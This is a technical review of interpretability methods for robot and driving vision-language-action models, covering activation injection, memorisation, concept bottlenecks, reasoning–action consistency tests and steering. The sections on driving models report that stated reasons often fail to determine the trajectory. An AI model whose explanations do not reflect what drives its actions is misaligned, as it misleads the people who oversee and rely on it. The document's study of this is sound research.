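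Grant and colleagues tested instruction patching in closed loop. When they replaced each LIBERO-Goal instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they also patched in the average activations that the true instruction produces at those positions, it succeeded in 137, compared with 139 with the instruction itself. An edit computed from a different task gave only 2 successes. The later layers still received the live camera images, so this is good evidence that activations at the instruction positions select the goal. The team used the same scenes in which it had recorded the activations, so the test doesn't show whether the arm would find a moved object.

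### Injecting a whole episode

Activation injection repeats the replacement at every step of a rollout. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy while it did task A in its own scene, then ran task B in a different scene and overwrote the live activations:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)}\leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

Here $H_t^{(\ell)}$ is the set of activations at layer $\ell$ and time $t$. The team reasoned that if the activations represent the idea of a task, the policy should apply that idea to the objects in scene B, but if they represent a path, the arm should move to where the objects of task A used to be.

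To judge the outcome, the team compared the direction of each action with the actions of both original rollouts:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^A)-\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^B)$$

The action under injection is $a_t^{\text{inj}}$. The cosine of two actions is 1 when they point in the same direction. A step counts as an override if $\Delta_t$ is above 0.05. The headline rate excludes near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

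The headline override rate excludes near-ties, so it can be high even when the injected task clearly wins only a minority of steps. For example, if 60 of 100 steps are near-ties, the injected task wins 39 and the other task wins one, the rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5 per cent. X-VLA is close to this example, with near-ties in 60 per cent of its steps. Its override rate is 99.8 per cent without near-ties and 39.5 per cent across all steps.

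| Policy | Episodes | Success on task B | Override, near-ties left out | Override, all steps | Measure used for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | action direction |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | action direction |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% or 52.8% | action direction or gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | one verdict per episode |
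| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% | gripper velocity |

The last GR00T figure covers only 180 episodes and uses a different measure, so near-ties alone don't explain the fall from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent. π0.5 is the only model whose rate barely changes with the counting method.

Even there, a high rate doesn't mean the arm retraced the path. In a test of 54 episodes on π0.5, Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the recorded steps before injecting them, and 87 per cent still counted as overrides. They also compared the shapes of whole gripper paths, allowing for differences in speed. The injected path was closer to task A in 90.7 per cent of LIBERO-Goal episodes but in only 45.8 per cent of the 24 episodes from the long tasks. They attribute the lower figure to injected rollouts that ended early.

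Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its design, in which the expert's layers alternate between reading the backbone and reading the action positions. But the 52.1 per cent may be due as much to their intervention as to the model. In the other VLAs they replaced a layer's full output, while in SmolVLA the code allowed them to replace only what the layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. The rest of the live activation stayed unchanged, so the injection was weaker.

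### Why 99.6 per cent is less surprising than it looks

The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, and the main experiment overwrote the output of the last two at all 50 action positions. No later layer reads the camera images, so nothing from scene B can affect the velocity that the expert outputs. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix on flow matching, where they derive the resulting action:

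$$x_{\text{final}}=a_A+(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A)$$

Here $a_A$ is the recorded action of task A, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the random noise that the two runs started from. When the team reused the noise of task A, the output matched the recorded action exactly. The simulated runs in the table used fresh noise, so they contain the extra term.

The injection therefore works much like playing back a recording. A policy that located every object perfectly would give the same result, because its last layer would also hold a finished movement rather than the concept of a cup. The 99.6 per cent result shows that the last two layers determine the action, which follows from the architecture, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are.

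Grant and colleagues also tested whether the effect arises simply because the injected activations are ones the policy would never meet in normal use. At the earlier of the two layers, only 0.4 per cent of them fell within the range that covers 95 per cent of natural activations. The team therefore injected random vectors of the same length that were at least as far from normal. The arm's movements then matched task A in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The content of the activations therefore matters, but this control does not show whether that content is an instruction or a recording of learned movements.

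Weaker injections are more informative because they leave the live scene some influence. With an even blend of recorded and live activations, 34 of 35 episodes counted as task A. With one part recorded to three parts live, only 4 did, but success on task B still fell from 97 to 54 per cent. The test covered seven pairs of tasks on one checkpoint.

Injecting only at the action positions, in earlier layers of the expert, would be a better test. The later layers could still read the new scene, so a policy that used the scene could correct the movement.

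### The robot arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a π0.5 model they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They injected activations from one task while instructing the model to do another. As before, they injected them at the expert's last two layers, but this time they reused the original noise.

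When the researchers injected the block-stacking task, the arm performed it in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected the toy task under the block-stacking instruction, the arm performed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first and did something else only after failing to grasp it. The arm performed the uninstructed task in 1 of 48 trials when they injected random vectors of the same length, and in none of 49 trials without injection.

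The team then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was now there, and then released at the recorded place. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object when given the matching instruction. The 50 trials therefore reflect the injected recording, which can't adapt to the new position, rather than the policy's normal behavior.

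The better evidence that policies memorize positions comes from ordinary rollouts with unaltered activations. Zhou and colleagues found such evidence by moving objects in simulation. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π0.5 usually went to an object's training position even when the model's attention followed the object to its new position. It is unclear why the UR10e policy performed better. Its demonstrations may have varied the objects' positions more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

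### Looking up a learned movement

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested memorisation without touching any activations. A diffusion policy generates an action sequence by removing noise step by step, much as a flow-matching expert does. The team trained one to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 different places, then compared each sequence it produced with those in its training data:

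$$S=1-\frac{d(\text{output},\,\text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\,\text{second nearest})}$$

The numerator is the distance from the output to the closest training sequence, and the denominator is the distance between the two closest training sequences. If those two are 10 centimetres apart and the output runs midway between them, $S$ is 0.5. If the output copies one exactly, $S$ is 1.

When the cup stood between training positions, the diffusion policy's output closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations, whereas a policy that had learned to aim would have produced a movement in between. Even a picture of a cat or a dog produced a movement from the training data. He and colleagues conclude that the policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and returning the movement that went with it. To test this, they built an explicit lookup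 table, which performed as well as the diffusion policy on relatively small datasets and used 0.34 per cent of the computing time.

They attribute the copying to training a large network on few examples. In a toy problem with points on a star-shaped curve, a network with about 9.5 million parameters reproduced its 20 training points and generated no points between them. When trained on 100,000 points, it learned the whole curve. LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task are closer to the first case, but a VLA starts from a backbone with extensive pretraining, so the result may not apply to it.

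A policy that acts as a lookup table can still respond to a changing scene, because it looks up a new short sequence of movements each time it receives a new image. If the cup moves to another place seen in the demonstrations, the arm can switch to the movement stored for that place. This differs from replaying a whole episode, and with enough demonstrations such a policy could succeed in many scenes by copying alone. It would fail where the nearest stored movement misses the object.

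The same score would work on π0.5. Researchers could fine-tune it on demonstrations with a bowl in known places, then put the bowl halfway between two of those places and compare the policy's first action chunks with the demonstrations. Scores near 1 would indicate that the policy was copying a demonstration, while scores near 0.5, with the gripper closing on the bowl, would indicate that it had located the bowl.

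## Explaining the decisions of self-driving cars

When a self-driving car brakes for no visible reason, its safety driver may have only seconds to react and can't repeat the drive with an object moved or an activation patched. Some engineers therefore build the explanation into the driving model. One approach makes the model base its decision on a list of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". Another has the model write out its reasons before it outputs a trajectory. Both state the reason in words, unlike the heat maps that NVIDIA drew for PilotNet. But the stated reason explains the decision only if changing it would have changed how the car drove.

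### A concept layer inside the planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The team came from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, and Nature published the work in September 2026. The planner it explains takes camera and lidar data, condenses them into a summary of the surroundings and outputs a trajectory. CW-Net sits in the middle. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it translates the summary into concepts and forces the last part of the planner to use them. In simplified form:

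$$h=f(x),\qquad c=\sigma(Wh+b),\qquad a=g(c)$$

Here $x$ is the sensor data, $h$ the summary, $c$ a list of concept scores between 0 and 1, and $a$ the trajectory. The middle step resembles a set of linear probes, one per concept, but here the rest of the network receives only the probes' outputs. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. A display in the car shows the active concepts during the drive.

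Training aimed to match the concept scores to labels and the trajectories to those of the planner without the concept layer. MIT News reports that the training set had 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the network drove almost as well as leading driving algorithms, with a difference of less than 1 per cent. The network was much less accurate at identifying concepts. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.31 for this task. If precision and recall were both 0.31, the network would miss 69 of every 100 real cases, and 69 of every 100 alerts would be false.

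### Three unexpected stops

On a private track, the test car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car stopped again. CW-Net's display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone had already ruled it out as the cause of the stop, which was the driver's explanation. CW-Net instead attributed the stop to the concept "approaching stopped vehicle". An engineer could test this by replaying the recorded sensor data with that concept's score set to zero. If the planner then planned to drive on, the score caused the stop. The test wouldn't show why the planner had learned to detect a vehicle there, so the link to the training data needs separate evidence.

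In another case, the car stopped near parked cars in a pick-up zone. Kenny and colleagues explained this stop with a different version of the network, in which the concept layer runs alongside the planner and doesn't influence the trajectory. This layer is therefore an ordinary probe, which can't show whether the planner used the information about the parked cars or the pick-up zone. To find out, an engineer could repeat the drive without the parked cars, then with the cars outside the zone.

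In the third case, the car consistently stopped in time for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that the planner had hardly registered the cyclist. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't basing its decisions on that detection and chose a trajectory that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency system applied the brakes. After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that this caution was justified.

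The cyclist case is the most useful of the three because the car's behaviour looked correct. A test that counted safe stops would have credited the planner with a stop made by the emergency system. The same problem can arise with any experimental planner that runs behind a safety layer. CW-Net drove the car through such a layer, which Motional engineers describe in *Lab2Car* (2024). When they tested a different learned planner on a track, a baseline setup led to two safety takeovers because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. Simulations confirmed that its trajectory would have ended in a collision.

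### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Tomov writes that the explanations directly determine driving behaviour and are in that sense "causally faithful". Part of this follows from the equations for the version with the concept layer in the main path. In that version, the trajectory $a=g(c)$ depends on the scene only through the concept scores $c$, so two scenes with identical scores must produce the same trajectory.

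But the equations don't show whether a score means what its name suggests. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.90 when a cyclist is near and the road is otherwise clear, and 0.97 when a truck is also coming the other way. If the last part of the planner brakes only above 0.95, the truck causes the braking, but the driver reads that the cyclist did because the display shows the same words in both scenes. This is called concept leakage. Training can produce it unintentionally because the network has to drive well using only the scores, so it can learn to use small differences in their values to encode information that the list of concepts leaves out.

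The preprint's figures are consistent with leakage. A planner that drove strictly by the named concepts, and got them wrong as often as an F1 of 0.31 implies, should probably have lost more than 1 per cent of its performance. There are other possible explanations, though. Most driving is uneventful and may hardly depend on the concepts, and a score too low to count as a detection can still be informative. Three tests would help to separate these explanations:

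- Round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the last part of the planner. If driving gets much worse, the planner was using more than the names.
- Train a probe on the scores to predict something that has no concept of its own, such as an oncoming truck. Success would show that the scores contain extra information.
- Exchange a score for one from another scene with the same label. The trajectory should stay almost the same.

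When an alert is false, the driver can't tell from its wording whether it explains the planner's decision. In the cone case, "approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribed the road but may have accurately explained why the planner stopped. A false alert can also come from a badly trained concept that the last part of the planner ignores. If the training labels contain systematic errors, the network will learn them, and a test against labels made by the same process won't reveal the problem.

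The guarantee also covers only the planner. In the cyclist case, no concept could have explained the stop, because the emergency system that caused it isn't part of the network. The display was useful because the expected concept was missing, and the driver had to notice that.

The evidence comes from one company's planner, an earlier experimental version that Tomov says had notable gaps. Three diagnoses on that planner can't show how often CW-Net would correctly explain failures in other designs, or failures whose causes aren't on its list of concepts.

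### Do the explanations help people?

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. The preprint reports an online study with 120 participants, and a later version adds one with 100 participants and scenes from Las Vegas. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) lists the published samples as nine Motional experts, 30 non-experts and 99 people who passed attention checks. MIT News reports a significant improvement in the online studies, meaning one that is unlikely to be due to chance but could still be small. It reports similar results with safety drivers on the track.

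Better prediction is a reasonable goal because a driver who expects a mistake can slow down early, but none of these studies showed that it reduces crashes. A person was also driving when the team recorded the public-road scenes, so they don't show how traffic would have responded to the planner's choices.

Reading the display also takes attention away from the road. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second glance. Online studies tend to miss this distraction because participants have nothing else to do. For example, *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a study of errors in car explanations, showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. A fair test of CW-Net would give drivers a real supervising task, with and without the display, and measure how quickly they took over and how often they missed a hazard outside the car. Until someone runs this test,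 there is a stronger case for CW-Net as a tool for engineers, who can study the concepts after the drive.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

A sentence can describe almost anything, including things missing from a list of concepts chosen in advance, so many driving VLAs generate text before they choose an action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce one sentence that links a manoeuvre to its cause, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps". AutoVLA writes a longer, structured argument, and ORION answers a series of questions about the scene.

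Such a model first generates text $z$ from the observation $o$, then generates the trajectory from both. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, contrast this with a strict chain:

$$\underbrace{p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid z,o)}_{\text{usual model}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid z)}_{\text{strict chain}}$$

In the strict chain, the trajectory depends on the cameras only through the text, so the text is a concept bottleneck written in sentences. In the usual model, the trajectory can also depend on the cameras directly, so the model may reach its decision without using the text that describes it. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Writing text can improve a model's driving even if the text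 doesn't accurately explain its decision.

### Editing the reasons

The direct test is to change the text while keeping the images fixed, and see whether the trajectory changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, using 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision it contained. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or substituted a decision from another scene.

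Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so the team also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory that follows from the model's own text, $a_T$ the one that follows from the edited text, and $D$ the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. The table gives $\Delta_T$ in metres. Its last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the team blanked the cameras.

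| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
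| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to removing their text than to changing its meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This is unsurprising because its planner receives a special planning vector, not the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but received additional reinforcement learning, which may explain why its response is more consistent.

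Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because changing the decision had at most 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car that obeyed an instruction to move half a metre to the left would score only about 15 per cent on Alpamayo-1.5's scale. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision also moved the end of its trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. But $D$ measures only distance, so a car that swerved left when the new decision was to go right would count as responsive. A better score would measure how far the car moves in the direction given in the new text.

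A self-driving car that always followed its written reason could be unsafe. If someone edits "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", the car should still stop for the pedestrian its cameras show. But in a car with this safeguard, the camera images can affect the decision separately from the written reason, so the written reason can't be the whole explanation.

### When the words match the movement

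An easier check is to compare the unedited text with the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right and recorded the side on which its trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The two matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance.

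Together with the editing results, these figures cast doubt on verifying explanations by checking whether they match the car's movement. AutoVLA's text usually matches its trajectory, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on the trajectory. The two could agree because the model produces each separately from the same images. Alpamayo-1.5 is the most sensitive to changes in meaning, but its stated direction doesn't predict where it goes.

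Alpamayo's low score may be partly due to the measure. Alpamayo's sentences often describe a small nudge around an obstacle. If the car nudges left on a road that bends right, it still ends up to the right. Comparing the trajectory with the centre of the lane would avoid this.

In 425 cases across three models, the team also edited the images to erase the object that the model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. The new text no longer cited the missing object, so the text depends on what is in view. However, the new trajectory didn't always carry out the manoeuvre described in the new text. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but doesn't report how often it occurred.

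### Conflicting results for one model

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative result for Alpamayo-1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. Inserting contradictory reasons barely changed the trajectories of the models they tested, and had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5's. By contrast, VLADriveBench, a study that used the CARLA driving simulator, found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning does shape its actions while ORION's does not, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026).

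The studies agree about ORION. For Alpamayo-1.5, two of the three found an effect, and the disagreement may come from the scenes they used. *CausalDriveBench* uses nuScenes, whereas Manalu and colleagues chose PhysicalAI-AV because it supplies images in Alpamayo's input format. Running the same edits on both datasets would show whether the choice of dataset explains the disagreement.

The rest of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify causes at all. For example, a car might drive through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked nearby. The light is an active cause of the car's movement. The pedestrian is dormant, because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road, and the van is a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four scored below the roughly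 46 per cent expected from guessing on this mix of two-option and four-option questions. Chembu and colleagues also found that training general vision-language models for driving lowered their scores by 2 to 34 percentage points.

Models' accuracy on the questions did not correlate significantly with their accuracy on 1,000 trajectories for altered scenes. The comparison included at most 13 models, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, it gives no support for choosing a car by how well it answers questions about causes.

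### Training the words and the action to agree

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the match between written reasoning and trajectories through training. They first used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check whether the description matches the scene, the justification matches the description, the chosen manoeuvre matches the justification, and the trajectory matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. On German roads, 61.4 per cent of responses were consistent from a planner rewarded for both trajectory accuracy and passing these checks, compared with 43.4 per cent from a planner rewarded for trajectory accuracy alone. The average trajectory error of the planner rewarded for both was about 4 per cent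 higher.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final planners, so part of the gain may reflect the way Gemini judges. But Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the examples, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the text produced the action.

The paper's harder test inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, the planner trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The Pinocchio planner gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in five scenes (7.6 per cent), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in three (4.6 per cent). The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes.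 The low scores of both models are a more reliable finding than the gap between them, although the scores may be low partly because the images were AI-generated and neither model had trained on such images.

### Robot arms

Researchers have run fewer tests of this kind on robot arms. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a method by Wu and colleagues that generates several candidate movements for a tabletop robot, simulates their outcomes and has a vision-language model choose one that fits the robot's written plan. This choice makes the plan affect the movement even if the policy ignored the plan when generating the candidates. How well the plan explains the movement depends on the quality of the simulation and of the vision-language model.

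π0.5 would be a convenient subject for the editing test, because it writes a subtask such as "pick up pillow" before it moves. Researchers could replace "pillow" with the name of another object in view and record which one the arm reaches for. π0.5 often went for a scene's usual target when Jiang and colleagues changed the object in the instruction, so the written subtask may well turn out to have less control over the arm than it appears to.

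## Correcting a fault by steering, editing or retraining

An engineer who has diagnosed a fault can fix it in four ways, and the fixes last for different lengths of time. Steering changes activations while the robot runs, and its effect ends when the engineer switches the steering off. Editing changes one model's weights by hand. Retraining changes weights with an optimiser and can also disturb skills the engineer wanted to keep. A change to the training data lasts longest, because it affects every policy later trained on that data.

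Each fix has a simpler alternative that needs no knowledge of the network's internals, such as a speed limit, a clearer instruction, ordinary fine-tuning or more demonstrations. Several published studies do not compare their fix with the alternative an engineer would try first.

### Adding a vector to the activations

The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector at every step:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

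Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike activation injection, which overwrites the activation, this method keeps the information about the live scene.

In an early example from 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a small agent that looked for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team computed $v$ by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting $v$ during a run made the agent largely ignore the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese more. The team also found channels that tracked the cheese's position, and changing the values in these channels could partly redirect the agent to other places.

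### Neurons for "slow" and "fast"

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum, $\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* projects each $w_i$ onto the vocabulary and groups neurons whose top words share a theme, such as "slow". It then fixes the activity of every neuron in the group $S$ at $\alpha$, which changes the layer's output by

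$$\Delta h=\sum_{i\in S}\big(\alpha-f_i(x)\big)\,w_i$$

This method needs no labels or training. On the long LIBERO tasks, "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move 28 per cent further on average than "slow" groups did, and 149 per cent further in the most extreme setting. These figures compare two interventions, so they don't show how much either one changed normal behaviour. The paper also gives no task success rates, so the faster arm may have failed more often.

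The team also used a UR5 robot arm with a π0-FAST model, which they had fine-tuned on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at three heights, all with the same instruction. Raising the activations of six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten rollouts. Doing the same to six random neurons had little effect, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. Steering the "high" neurons barely changed the path. The team suggests that the model may already treat its normal path as high.

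The robot test of speed is weaker evidence because the team computed the steered actions at each step but executed only the unsteered ones. Steering with the "slow" neurons shortened the planned movements, but the arm never carried out the task slowly. The paper also warns that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### Steering only as far as necessary

A fixed vector steers the policy even when the policy is already behaving correctly. Buurmeijer and colleagues avoid this with a linear probe, which they call an observer, and a controller that acts only when the observer's prediction is outside a permitted range. The current version of their paper reports that observers could read robot states and, less accurately, actions from all four VLAs tested, including OpenVLA.

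The observer predicts a quantity $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$ from $x$, the average activation over all positions. If $\hat\xi$ is above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings the prediction down to the limit:

$$u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

A matching formula covers predictions below the lower limit, and $u$ is zero between the limits. Suppose $W=(0.06,\,0.08)$, $b=0$ and $x=(1,\,1.5)$, so the predicted lift is 0.18 metres. With an upper limit of 0.10 metres, the controller adds $(-0.48,\,-0.64)$, which lowers the prediction to 0.10. The controller adds the same vector at every position, and the paper proves that this is the smallest overall change that shifts the average by $u$.

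The formula guarantees only that the observer's prediction will be within the limits, so the arm's behaviour has to be tested separately. In LIBERO-Spatial, the team required π0.5 to lift objects by less than 10 centimetres or by more than 20 while carrying them. Steering substantially increased compliance while keeping task success high, and added about 1 per cent to computing time. Changing the prompt made no meaningful difference. Generating up to 100 candidate action chunks and choosing one that complied took almost seven times as long, and compliance stayed below 10 per cent.

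But clipping the commanded movement also worked well. It needed tuning only for the lower limit, where a margin of 4 centimetres made the correction start early enough. Clipping is therefore a good first choice for an engineer who wants to limit height or speed, and it doesn't depend on the network's internals.

Clipping can't tell an arm which part of a mug to hold. For faults like this, steering did better than the alternatives the team tried. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which π0.5 did what the team wanted:

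| Desired behaviour | Rollouts | No change | Changed prompt | Neurons chosen by vocabulary | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

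Steering by vocabulary nearly solved the oven task but made the arm grasp the wine bottle in the wrong place almost every time. The true failure rate behind the perfect scores in the last column could still be as high as about 6 per cent, even with 50 successes in 50 trials. In the blender and oven tests, success meant only handling the chosen object, and the team didn't test whether the arm could finish the task.

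Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers for the robot tasks on the same 50 unsteered rollouts that appear in the "no change" column. In the mug task, the policy grasped the mug by its handle in only seven of those rollouts. The method needs labelled examples of the desired behaviour, so it suits a policy that already behaves correctly some of the time. An engineer could instead collect demonstrations of the handle grasp and fine-tune the policy on them. The team didn't compare the two methods, so it is unknown whether steering beats fine-tuning for a permanent fault.

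### Redirecting the policy to another object or task

Steering can also combine tasks that a policy has learned separately. In *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent* (2025), Li averaged π0's activations at the text positions across the demonstrations of each task. During a rollout, he gradually shifted from one task's average to the other's, so that the arm began with the first task and ended with the second. On 20 new combinations of LIBERO tasks, the steered π0 succeeded 83 per cent of the time, whereas existing VLAs succeeded less than 15 per cent. A useful comparison would be to simply switch the written instruction halfway through.

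*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) redirects a policy by editing a few learned features. Its dictionary is like a sparse autoencoder's, except that each feature is a block of three numbers instead of one, so one feature can follow a curve. The team told a VLA called MolmoAct2 to put one object in a basket, then changed the features at the position of that object's noun to the values they take for a different object.

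When the team edited an average of 2.3 blocks, the arm reached for the substitute object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. When they edited an average of 2.5 ordinary autoencoder features, it reached for the substitute in 53 trials and put it in the basket in 45. But ordinary features transferred better to held-out conditions when the team edited image patches instead and measured only the first predicted movement. They reproduced 97 per cent of the effect of full activation patching, compared with 85 per cent for the standard blocks.

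The noun edit copies the feature values that the other noun produces, so an engineer could type that noun instead. The paper reports no closed-loop results for typing the other noun. The experiment is good evidence that the features control which object the policy chooses, but it doesn't yet give an engineer a reason to edit them. An engineer would have a reason if the edit worked in scenes where the policy ignores a changed instruction, as π0.5 often does on LIBERO.

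### Editing the weights

An engineer can make a steering change permanent by building it into the weights. For example, a network can lose access to a direction $v$ of length 1 if the engineer removes that direction from the next layer's weight matrix:

$$W'=W\,(I-vv^\top)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The next layer's output then no longer depends on how strongly $v$ is present, and the robot needs no extra code.

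In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game where a character runs past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. They broke the activations of a convolutional layer into a few features and calculated how much each one raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward. Some features responded to particular hazards.

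If those interpretations were correct, an agent that couldn't use the buzzsaw feature should be killed by buzzsaws but otherwise play normally. The team edited the agent's weights to blind it to chosen hazards, then counted its failures by cause. Deaths from the chosen hazard rose, and the agent's other abilities didn't measurably change. But the edited agent still handled buzzsaws better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so it must have had another way to detect them.

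These edits created faults on purpose. To repair a fault, an engineer would have to remove a harmful dependence, such as one on background colour, without damaging anything useful that shares the same direction. If the network has a second way to detect the background colour, as the CoinRun agent had for buzzsaws, the fault could survive the edit. The experiment didn't compare editing with further training, and it appears that nobody has tested this kind of weight editing as a way to repair VLAs.

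### Retraining selected attention heads

Most engineers adapt a VLA to a new task by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Standard LoRA adds these corrections throughout the model.

Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, train only the parts of the backbone that seem relevant to the task. Their method is called Robotic Steering, although it changes weights rather than activations. It runs 20 demonstrations through the model and records the output of each of the backbone's 144 attention heads. For every moment $t$, it finds the $k$ moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, and averages their actions to get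 a prediction $\hat a_t$. The head's score is its average error over $N$ moments:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\lVert \hat a_t-a_t\rVert^2$$

A low score means the head gives similar outputs in situations that require similar actions. The method selects the 20 heads with the lowest scores and trains them together with the backbone's feed-forward layers and a few small modules. The vision encoder and the action expert's transformer layers stay fixed.

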